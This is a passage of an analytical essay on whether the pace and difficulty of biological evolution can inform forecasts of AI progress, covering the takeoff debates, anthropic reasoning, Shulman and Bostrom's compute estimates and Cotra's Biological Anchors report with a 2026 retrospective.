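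Evolution's speed also varies with what is evolving. *A misguided article on why the theory of evolution is obsolete*, a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, describes Nilsson and Pelger's 1994 model, in which a light-sensitive spot could become a camera eye in a few hundred thousand years under cautious assumptions about mutation and selection. The figure Harari gave in London was wrong by a factor of thousands for dinosaurs but would have been about right for an eye. So even when measured in years, evolution has no single pace to compare with that of AI.

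### What AI inherits from people

Both evolution and AI research have produced vision, which is one of the best cases for premise 1. Animals took hundreds of millions of years to evolve good eyes and the brains to interpret what they see, while neural networks learned to name the objects in photographs within a few years. But people had already invented the camera, taken the photographs and labelled them correctly, so the networks were learning to reproduce judgements that human visual systems had already made.

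Language models inherit even more. Scientific American's *New Twist Added to the Role of Culture in Human Evolution* describes simple stone flakes that early members of the human line made in Africa 2.6 million years ago, and mentions older tool marks on animal bones. Modern apes can't learn to strike such flakes deliberately, even with intensive coaching. Speech, farming, writing and science came later, and a model trained on a few trillion words gets the results without repeating the work. Learning what others have worked out is easier than working it out, so a student who learns calculus in a year has not worked hundreds of times as fast as the mathematicians who spent centuries developing it.

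Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, asks in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* why evolution took billions of years to produce a technological civilisation if a fairly simple learning method is enough. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of what human minds do.) Part of his answer is that a good learner needs a culture full of ideas to learn from. Early humans didn't have one, and sharing ideas was pointless until others were listening, and vice versa, which is a problem AI developers have never faced.

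Inheritance from humans doesn't explain all of AI's progress. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, without any human games, and after three days it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. People had supplied the rules, the network's design and a program that could play millions of games without error, but AlphaGo Zero found good moves that it had not copied. AlphaEvolve's improvements on open mathematical problems also go beyond imitation.

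The fast progress of recent years is hard to extrapolate because it combines catching up with what people already knew and going beyond it. Catching up can be very fast, and its speed is little evidence of how fast AI will progress afterwards. The comparison with evolution makes the two harder to tell apart, because in that comparison everything AI can do counts as a product of the years since AI began.

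### Which part of biology resembles training

Byrnes also asks what AI training corresponds to in biology. He starts with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm chooses moves based on the screen, and an outer algorithm edits the inner one until it plays well. Human intelligence can seem to have the same structure, with natural selection as the outer algorithm and the brain as the inner one. On that view, training a network is a sped-up version of evolution.

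Byrnes thinks this analogy matches the wrong things. In his version, the human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write to train and run the system. A person's learning from birth to adulthood corresponds to training, and the adult corresponds to the trained system. Engineers design the learner, as evolution did for humans, so nothing in the machine corresponds to evolution.

Byrnes supports this with the record of engineering. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds and the principles of flight rather than breeding generations of random flying machines, and every well-known learning algorithm came from people who understood roughly how it worked. He expects this to continue because automated search is best for producing things that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as a program that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms follow fairly simple principles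 but can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so trying out millions of them would take far too much compute. He admits that GPT-3 is a partial exception, because it can to some extent learn from the text it is reading, an ability that gradient descent found and no engineer wrote.

If Byrnes is right, a training run should be compared with a childhood rather than with the history of life. A three-month run is about 80 times as fast as 20 years of growing up. Measured by words instead of time, however, AI looks extremely slow. Researchers who study language learning commonly assume that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while GPT-4 was trained on tens of thousands of times as many. Neither ratio is close to those in the table.

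Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, uses a similar picture to explain why humans progressed so suddenly. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues against the idea that AI will leap ahead in many fields at once, as humans did, while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per person per generation. In most species, he says, death wipes out nearly all of that learning, but human culture saves some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

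On this account, our ancestors leapt ahead because culture suddenly reduced an enormous waste of learning. AI developers don't train billions of networks and delete them all to make one small change to the design. Pope doubts that OpenAI's experiments with GPT-4's design together used as much computation as the final training run. Because AI development has no comparable waste to reduce, he sees no reason to expect a comparable leap. He concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop.

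His figure of 100,000 has the same weakness as the other ratios. He counts one update in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, although he thinks the brain's update is probably better. His biology is also too simple. Stout and Hecht (2017) note that many animals reliably pass behavioural traditions to their young. Scientists dispute whether any other species has *cumulative* culture, in which each generation builds on what the last one knew. They also disagree about why humans have so much of it, and one kind of explanation is that individual humans first evolved greater intelligence, and richer culture followed. In that case, the leap involved more than keeping knowledge that every earlier species had lost.

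*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope's conclusion is too broad. Explaining one episode in human history would not rule out every other comparison with evolution, and the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. This objection is reasonable, since evolution may be informative about other questions. But Pope needs only a weaker claim about speed. If evolution's pace came from conditions that AI development doesn't share, a forecaster can't apply that pace to AI, even if Pope has misidentified those conditions.

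Training a neural network corresponds partly to evolution and partly to learning within a lifetime. A newborn's brain already has much useful structure, whereas a new network starts with random parameters, so training has to produce some of the structure that evolution gave the baby. The closest counterpart to the brain's evolution is the redesign work engineers do between one model and the next. That work has taken decades instead of hundreds of millions of years, but its pace depends on how fast people do research.

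### Evolution had no steady pace towards intelligence

Even if AI progress matched biological evolution perfectly, we would still have to choose which part of evolution to compare it with. Bacteria and other cells without mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, have stayed microscopic through 3.5 billion years of mutation and selection. *What are the fundamentals of evolutionary biology?* (2016) attributes the evolution of larger organisms to an extremely unlikely accident, in which one cell swallowed another and failed to digest it. The swallowed cell's descendants became mitochondria. A similar accident gave rise to algae and then plants.

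The last stretch of human evolution was quick. Early members of the human line had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Modern brains average about 1,350, and most of that growth happened within the last three million years. *The cultural evolution of technology* describes how humans spread out of Africa about 60,000 years ago and, by about 10,000 years ago, lived as foragers in every land habitat except Antarctica and some remote islands. Their abilities grew over that period without any increase in brain size. Someone using brain size to forecast human abilities 60,000 years ago would have predicted almost no change.

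AI researchers have argued for years about what this late burst implies. In an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky takes it as evidence that a small improvement in design can produce a huge gain in ability. He says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain's technology but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it had shaped our ancestors for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, yet people with the same brains later worked out nuclear physics. He concludes that there must be small changes that open up many fields at once, and that AI developers might come across one.

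Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, had already offered another explanation. He argued that natural selection wasn't favouring science, technology or the accumulation of culture in chimpanzees. An ape that passed on knowledge gained little, however much its descendants might have benefited. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could therefore remain unused for a very long time. The abilities improved rapidly once circumstances changed and selection began to favour them. AI developers aim at usefulness from the start, so Christiano expects them to make such improvements along the way and progress more smoothly.

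Yudkowsky replies that this shows only that things might go differently with AI, not that they will go smoothly. He accepts that gradient descent on large networks follows a somewhat smoother path than evolution did, but he thinks the more general kind of ability is still there to find.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo considered Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, partly because culture may be of little use until a species is already good at other things. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$ and the skill dies out at the first failure, it lasts on average for $1/(1-p)$ attempts. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the average from 10 to 20, so a modest gain in memory or attention could make culture abruptly more valuable. Ngo put 40% on this kind of explanation for the lack of advanced culture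 in other species, 45% on Christiano's and 15% on the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for such species to evolve. He also gave only a 30% chance that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement, pointing out that the field once dismissed neural networks for years.

In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, answers that developers don't need to be clever for Christiano's argument to work. They only need to keep judging systems by their usefulness, which evolution never did. He compares evolution to a physics student who ignores abstract algebra for years, then learns it quickly when physics requires it. The student's algebra improves suddenly because the student has only just started trying, so it would be odd to predict similar jumps in physics from it.

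This dispute is hard to settle because human civilisation arose only once, and each side can explain it. Shah is right that selection for a different target would produce a sudden jump on its own, so the human case is weaker evidence for sudden jumps in AI than Yudkowsky suggests, though it doesn't rule them out. Neither of them uses the 3.5 billion years before humans to estimate how fast AI should progress. If Yudkowsky is right, extending a smooth trend could greatly underestimate future AI. Neither he nor Christiano supports a forecast of steady progress.

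### Kurzweil's single curve

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil treats biology and technology as one accelerating process, in which each stage uses the products of the last to create the next. DNA made more complex organisms possible, brains made tools possible, and tools help people build better tools. If he is right, evolution's history bears on AI's future, because AI is the latest part of the same process.

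His best-known chart plots milestones by how long ago they happened and how long the next one took to arrive. They include the first cells, the Cambrian explosion of animal life, walking upright, writing, the industrial revolution and the personal computer. The gaps between them shrink from billions of years to decades. Both scales are logarithmic, meaning each equal step multiplies the time by ten, and the points fall close to a straight line.

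The biologist PZ Myers and other critics objected that Kurzweil had chosen milestones that fit. The arithmetic shows how easily that can happen. Suppose someone picks a milestone $t$ years ago and then another three times closer to the present, at $t/3$, and continues in the same way. The gap after each milestone is

$$t - \frac{t}{3} = \frac{2t}{3},$$

which is always the same fraction of $t$ and so gives a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's scales. The list needs only to describe recent times in more detail than remote ones, as most history books do. The method would also have worked in 1500. A scholar of that time could have listed the creation of the world, the great empires, the fall of Rome and the printing press, and concluded that events were speeding up towards 1500.

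Kurzweil answered by plotting 15 lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they clustered around the same line. That makes deliberate selection unlikely, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the people who compiled the lists also knew and cared more about recent events. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose collection of milestones Kurzweil used, reached the opposite forecast from the same milestones and expected the rate of change to peak and then decline.

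Kurzweil's mechanism, in which better tools help people make better tools, is more convincing than his curve. Engineers do use computers to design computers, for example. But the size of that effect has to be estimated by measuring the tools, not from the interval between the first cells and the first animals.

### What guidance does to the pace

AI can move faster than evolution largely because engineers guide it. In *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper mainly about whether AI will evolve selfish drives, Boudry and Friederich point out that engineers can partly predict what a change will do, so they can make large leaps and replace whole designs, whereas natural selection mostly makes small modifications. Engineers also copy each other. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most language models, in 2017, and within a few years nearly every major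 AI company was using it. Whales and bats, by contrast, had to evolve sonar separately.

The same guidance makes AI's pace depend on what people choose to do and pay for. They can also stop development, as OpenAI did when it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. Natural selection continued for billions of years without funding or anyone's permission. A defender of Harari's argument who stresses how directed AI development is must therefore concede that, unlike evolution, it needs people to keep it going.

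To guide training, developers also need a way to score the results. A program can check a proof or test a piece of code within seconds, but judging whether a diplomatic strategy was wise may take years, and people may never agree. Reinforcement learning therefore works most easily on abilities that a program can score. Ngo suggests that developers may train systems on whatever demanding tasks are easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over to others. The skills may well carry over, at least in part, but rapid progress on scored tasks doesn't establish equally rapid progress on everything else, and premise 4 requires something close to that.

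One reply is that people may soon stop setting the pace, because AI now does part of the research. Pope doubts the comparison with evolution, but allows that this could sharply accelerate progress around the time when AI contributes more than humans do. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

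These are the companies' own figures, and both companies have an interest in seeming to be ahead. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and humans still supervised that work. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. A share of code is also a poor measure of progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

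In one outside check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and newer models may do better.

If the 26% is a share of working time, AI completes its part instantly and everything else takes as long as before, research would go $1/(1-0.26)$, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger if AI also takes on projects that nobody would otherwise have attempted, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking its work. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still remarkable, and if the share approached 100%, the pace of AI progress would depend much less on human researchers. Evolution offers no precedent for judging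 whether such gains would compound, since no animal before us could deliberately redesign its own kind.

Because of these differences between the two processes, premise 2 fails as a measured comparison. Premise 1 is loosely true, because people have built in decades some abilities that took evolution hundreds of millions of years. But AI inherited much of what it can do, and there is no unit for expressing that contrast as a rate that a forecaster could project. The differences do not affect premise 3. AI's recent pace may last for decades or end soon, and the evidence for either has to come from AI's own record and from whatever has been driving its progress.

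## Evolution as evidence of what building intelligence takes

A forecaster who gives up on evolution as a measure of speed can still use it to judge how hard the task is. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so engineers, who understand at least a little, ought to manage it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this in 1976 and compared AI with flight, since birds, bats and insects flew long before people built aeroplanes. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, discuss a later version by the philosopher David Chalmers, which runs roughly:

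1. Evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary physical means.
2. If evolution could do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably build human-level AI before long.

Almost no scientists dispute the first line. The second is harder to defend, especially because "before long" turns a claim about what is possible into a claim about when it will happen.

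Shulman and Bostrom describe two ways to support it. One treats evolution's success as a sign of how difficult the problem is. If a blind search found a design for intelligence, such designs can't be very rare, and engineers should find one sooner. But this assumes that engineers are good at finding designs, and evolution provides no evidence of that. Anyone with enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need the evidence from evolution, because they would expect engineers to solve even the problems that evolution couldn't.

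The other way is more literal. A fast enough computer could repeat what natural selection did by running evolutionary algorithms, which mutate and select programs. This would depend on having enough computing power rather than on researchers' ingenuity.

Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* treats evolution as an upper bound on how hard a problem is for engineers. People used theory and planning to master fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are hard for evolution, and they needed far fewer trials than evolution does. So a problem that evolution did solve should usually be easier still for engineers. But nobody has built a machine that, like a weed, grows from a seed, repairs itself and makes copies of itself out of air, water and soil.

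### Every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved

Both versions assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve. The fact that it evolved on Earth supports this assumption less than it appears to.

Human-level intelligence might appear on most planets that have life, or it might take so much luck that it appears on only one in $10^{1000}$. In either case, everyone who wonders how likely this is lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Similarly, you can't work out the odds of winning a lottery by surveying only the winners.

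Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and whales have. A civilisation could easily arise on a planet where no animal has sonar. If one theory predicts sonar on 1% of planets with civilisations and another predicts it on 90%, finding sonar on Earth favours the second theory by 90 to 1. Finding intelligence on Earth doesn't favour one theory of how easily intelligence evolves over another, since we would find it whichever theory were true.

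At least, this is true under one of the two main rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all observers of your kind. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also a reason to favour theories on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom compare the two with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. With self-sampling, you start at fifty-fifty. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails, so the probability of heads becomes

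$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}.$$

With self-indication, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, so the two factors cancel and you end up at fifty-fifty.

Under self-sampling, the fact that we evolved intelligence doesn't change the odds between the easy and the hard theory. Under self-indication, it multiplies the odds in favor of the easy theory by about $10^{1000}$, because that theory predicts that many times more planets with people like us. Even if biologists had evidence that made the hard theory a trillion trillion times as probable, the odds would still favor the easy theory by about $10^{976}$ to 1.

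Shulman uses the example of a radio show to make self-indication more intuitive. The host tosses a coin and phones one listener if it lands heads or 100 if it lands tails. Almost everyone agrees that if your phone rings, you should think tails far more likely. The dispute is over whether existing is like getting the call, since a listener who isn't called can notice that, but someone who was never born can't notice anything.

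Self-indication also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one, which many people find hard to accept. The weakness of self-sampling is that its answer can depend on who counts as an observer "of your kind", and nobody has a settled way to decide that. People who accept self-indication can regard the feasibility argument as nearly proven, but everyone else has to look at the details of what happened on Earth.

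### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Every step on the way to humans had to happen once for us to be here, but none had to happen again. If a step evolved independently more than once, which biologists call *convergent evolution*, it probably wasn't very hard.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely simple nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One crow, called Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without any training. Elephants also evolved intelligence separately from humans. Going from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore did not require an extremely improbable event.

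Some important steps in the evolution of intelligence could still have needed a rare stroke of luck. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, and that early design may have had some rare feature that later made larger brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many separate lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Octopus intelligence might also be a dead end, like a chess program that nobody can extend into a general reasoner. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that doing so is difficult, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following, and humans did help to wipe out their closest relatives.

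Dates provide evidence of another sort. Intelligent life took about 4.4 billion years to appear, and the Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion more. Call a step *hard* if it would take longer than that whole 5.5-billion-year period on average. The chance of completing $n$ such steps, one after another, within a time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. So among the few planets that complete all of them in time, the share that finish within the first four-fifths of the period, as Earth did, is

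$$0.8^{\,n}.$$

With three hard steps, the share is about half. With seven it is 21%, a figure Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson, and with twenty it is about 1%. A history with hundreds of hard steps would almost always finish close to the deadline, so we can practically rule it out.

Under the same model, few hard steps are likely to have occurred recently. Suppose there were seven and the last one produced humans. The other six would fall at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is less than 1%. This is encouraging for engineers, who may not have to repeat the early steps, since building a computer doesn't require reinventing cells or multicellular bodies.

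However, the model limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. Hanson compares the steps to locks that a burglar must pick within an hour. If we hear only about the burglars who succeed, a lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years will both seem to take less than an hour. A single step between ape and human, or in the design of the first neurons, could still have been arbitrarily unlikely.

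The physicist Brandon Carter drew a gloomier conclusion from the same dates in 1983. He argued that the typical time to evolve intelligence could be almost anything, from millions of years to far longer than the age of the universe. If it were very short, most civilisations would have appeared early on their planets, and ours didn't. A match with the lifetime of a star would be a coincidence, so the time is probably very long, which would make intelligence rare and Earth lucky. His conclusion depends on starting with a range of possible times so wide that a few billion years is unlikely, and there is little biological evidence for choosing that range.

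Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects weaken the feasibility argument but do not refute it. That seems fair, though the question is somewhat less urgent now than it was in 2012. Engineers have since built programs that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, and these programs are better evidence of what engineers can build than the abilities of octopuses are.

### The cost of running evolution again

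For the literal version of the argument, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate every nervous system in the history of animals. They started with about $10^{19}$ insects alive at any time and assumed that each has $10^5$ neurons, as a fruit fly does. This is generous, because most small insects have only a few thousand. They multiplied the resulting $10^{24}$ neurons by ten to cover other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, and got $10^{25}$. Simulating a billion years within one year multiplies the required speed by $10^9$.

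The remaining factor is how much arithmetic it takes to simulate one neuron, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second. Detailed models can take about ten billion, while models that treat groups of neurons together may take only about one per neuron. The paper's range is $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP per second. The upper figure follows from these inputs, but the lower one seems to be a mistake, since $10^{25} \times 10^9 \times 1$ is $10^{34}$.

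Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world, managed $10^{16}$ floating-point operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, closing a gap of 15 to 28 factors of ten would take between 100 and 190 years, or at least 120 with the corrected lower figure. More machines or a longer run could make up only a few of those factors of ten.

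An engineer could avoid a lot of evolution's waste, though. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and it often worked against bigger brains because they use energy and take time to mature. In dangerous surroundings, an animal might die before it benefited from what it had learned. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that were evolving too. Mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring, the effects of one mutation didn't guide which similar ones were tried next, and a design could persist for ages because no small change would improve it. An engineer running an evolutionary algorithm could score programs directly on reasoning, give them gradually harder tests and avoid repeating known failures.

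Shulman and Bostrom thought these savings might amount to 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, but could not tell which. That uncertainty makes the estimate almost useless as a forecast. If the savings were 25 factors of ten, a good personal computer from about 1990 could have met their low estimate in a year, whereas with savings of only five, their high estimate would still require $10^{39}$ FLOP per second.

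But a programmer also has to simulate an environment, whereas animals evolved in the real world. An abstract world of puzzles and games might be enough, and Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial environment would probably work better than a copy of nature. If programs had to live in a physically accurate world to become intelligent, however, the amount of computation would be infeasible. And if intelligence on Earth was a fluke, a programmer might have to simulate a vast number of planets to produce it once.

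### Cotra's Biological Anchors

The best-known attempt to derive a date from such numbers is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The report, usually called Biological Anchors, concerned *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and didn't represent the foundation's official view.

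The basic idea is simple. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains that the report treats computation as the bottleneck. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, and then how soon somebody could afford them. What a developer can afford in year $t$ is

$$E(t) = \text{spending} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}.$$

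Algorithmic efficiency is set to 1 in 2020 and rises as researchers find ways to get the same result with less computation. The product is *effective compute*, $E(t)$. The forecast date is the year $E(t)$ reaches the requirement.

For the requirement, Cotra used six quantities from biology, or "anchors". Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a detailed review that the blogger Scott Alexander published in 2022, lists the weight that she gave to each. The FLOP figures below are her medians for 2020:

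| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | FLOP needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | Network with about as many parameters as the genome can specify | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
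| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized network that gets feedback after years | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the neural activity in the evolution of animals | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, which leaves 10% for the possibility that none of the six would be enough.

The network anchors start from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Cotra assumed that artificial networks would need ten times as much to do the same work. From that she worked out how many parameters such a network would have, and used measurements from existing networks to estimate how much training it would need. Longer waits for feedback multiply the computation needed for training, because the network learns less from each hour of experience. The lifetime anchor starts by multiplying $10^{15}$ FLOP per second by the billion or so seconds of childhood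 and adolescence, which gives $10^{24}$ FLOP. OpenAI had already used nearly a third of that to train GPT-3, which was nowhere near transformative, and Cotra's median for this anchor is 10,000 times higher than $10^{24}$.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation for evolution. She assumed that the average ancestor was tiny and computed about as much as a nematode, a microscopic worm, and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed about $10^{25}$ FLOP per second. Over a billion years, which she rounded to $10^{16}$ seconds, that makes

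$$10^{25} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Treating every animal as a worm is a reasonable simplification because large animals are rare and humans are recent. By Cotra's figures, today's seven or eight billion people perform nearly as much computation as all those worms, but humans have done so for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, gives the evolution anchor as $10^{45}$. The calculation that Sempere quotes and Alexander's earlier review both have $10^{41}$, so $10^{45}$ is probably a mistake. Shulman and Bostrom's corrected lower figure, run for a year, comes to $3 \times 10^{41}$, which is close to Cotra's total. The agreement is less impressive because it depends on their least compute-intensive neuron model, which, like Cotra's estimate, gives all animals together about $10^{25}$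 FLOP per second. Their most detailed model would make the total ten billion times higher.

In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP, so $10^{41}$ FLOP would have cost $10^{24}$ dollars, or more than ten billion years of the world's economic output. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost a billion dollars in 2025, with spending doubling every two years after that until it reached about 1% of the economy. She also expected better algorithms to halve most of the requirements every two or three years, up to a limit. For the evolution anchor, the limit was a factor of 100,000, which would lower the requirement to $10^{36}$ FLOP by 2100.

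Combining all six anchors, she found a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The evolution anchor had little effect on the median because most of its probability lay so far in the future that it mainly stretched the late end of the forecast. Alexander tested this by doubling its weight, dropping the long-horizon anchor, cutting the assumed spending by 90% and slowing the fall in prices, among other changes. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

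### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue from 2021, he takes Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by about 2010 as his first example. He argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing power people have, which is easy to plot on a graph; how fast they learn about thinking and algorithms, which is much harder to measure; and how much computation AI needs at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing". A large error in any of these ruins the forecast, so plotting computing power carefully is not enough.

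He is confident that people will eventually build human-level AI, because brains prove that it is possible and researchers keep trying. He is also confident that doing so can take less computation than a brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to rely on huge numbers of slow parallel steps, while a computer can perform a billion steps one after another. He also says the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. That is weaker evidence, because a brain could waste energy on each operation without performing more operations than necessary. But none of these arguments depends on the brain's exact efficiency. If the amount of computation needed depends on what the builders know, how much a worm or a brain computes can't determine when they will succeed.

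Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, replied that Cotra had not assumed AI would arrive by the method whose cost she estimated, and that her estimate works better as a bound on how late transformative AI is likely to arrive. Once developers can afford an expensive method that would probably work, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by that method or a cheaper one. A surprising new idea would then make AI arrive earlier than the forecast. Cotra had said much the same in her report, but she also thought her estimates left out some obstacles, so she treated the result as a rough central guess.

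Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. A bound holds only if the compute-intensive method works, and he doubted that it would. He suspected that a network with GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained the same way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Later language models have far surpassed GPT-3, but developers also added reinforcement learning and long chains of written reasoning, so the models' success doesn't cleanly test his suspicion about scaling alone.

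Karnofsky's reply only partly works for the evolution anchor. Evolution is one of the few processes known to have produced intelligence, so the $10^{41}$ FLOP estimated for rerunning it looks like a natural upper limit. But that figure covers only the brains, and Cotra granted that a suitable environment would take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game. Treating it as an upper limit also assumes that a second run would succeed, which we can't take for granted because of the observation selection effect. Even a sound upper limit wouldn't rule out early dates, since it is compatible with somebody building human-level AI next year with a trillionth of that computation.

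### What happened to the forecast by 2026

In 2025 John Crox partly tested Cotra's forecast by comparing her assumptions, and those of a later model by Tom Davidson, with data collected by Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten used his comparison in the 2026 retrospective. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

She had been close on spending and on the price of computation, even though she made the forecast before the boom in data centres. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of her total error, measured on a logarithmic scale. She expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but the measured figure was 200%, meaning that each year developers needed only a third as much computation for the same result. Her forecast of 3.6-fold combined annual growth, divided by 1.3 for algorithms, implies that actual computation would grow about 2.8-fold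 a year. Measured growth in actual computation alone was 3.6-fold.

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test. She also said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Later research suggested that she should have assumed a factor higher than 1.7, not lower, because efficiency improves faster on difficult tasks, where more improvements remain to be found.

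A small difference in yearly growth has a large effect over such distances. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and the goal at about twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, closing the gap takes

$$T = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

years. That is about 22 years for $g = 3.6$ and 12 for $g = 10.7$, so from 2020 the goal moves from about 2042 to about 2032. With the unadjusted figure for algorithms, $g$ would have been about 4.7 and the wait about 18 years. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow.

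The choice among the network anchors can change the result about as much as the error in growth does. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which makes a difference of nearly 13 years at the lower growth rate and 7 at the higher one. The retrospective plays down this choice on the grounds that it hardly matters compared with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. But the anchors have mattered less to the result because Cotra averaged them, and the high ones offset the low ones.

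Alexander concludes that the method was good but that one badly estimated number threw off the result. When Crox put the measured growth into Davidson's model, it produced a date of 2030, which Alexander says matches what people in the field now expect. Matching current opinion doesn't show that the method works, however. The comparison checked only how fast effective compute grew, and nobody can check how much is needed until somebody builds such a system. On the retrospective's figures, effective compute would have passed the lifetime anchor's $10^{28}$ around the end of 2024. Nothing like a second Industrial Revolution followed within two years, so that anchor was probably too low. Effective compute would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2027 and the medium-horizon one about three and a half years later, so these more heavily weighted anchors have not yet been tested.

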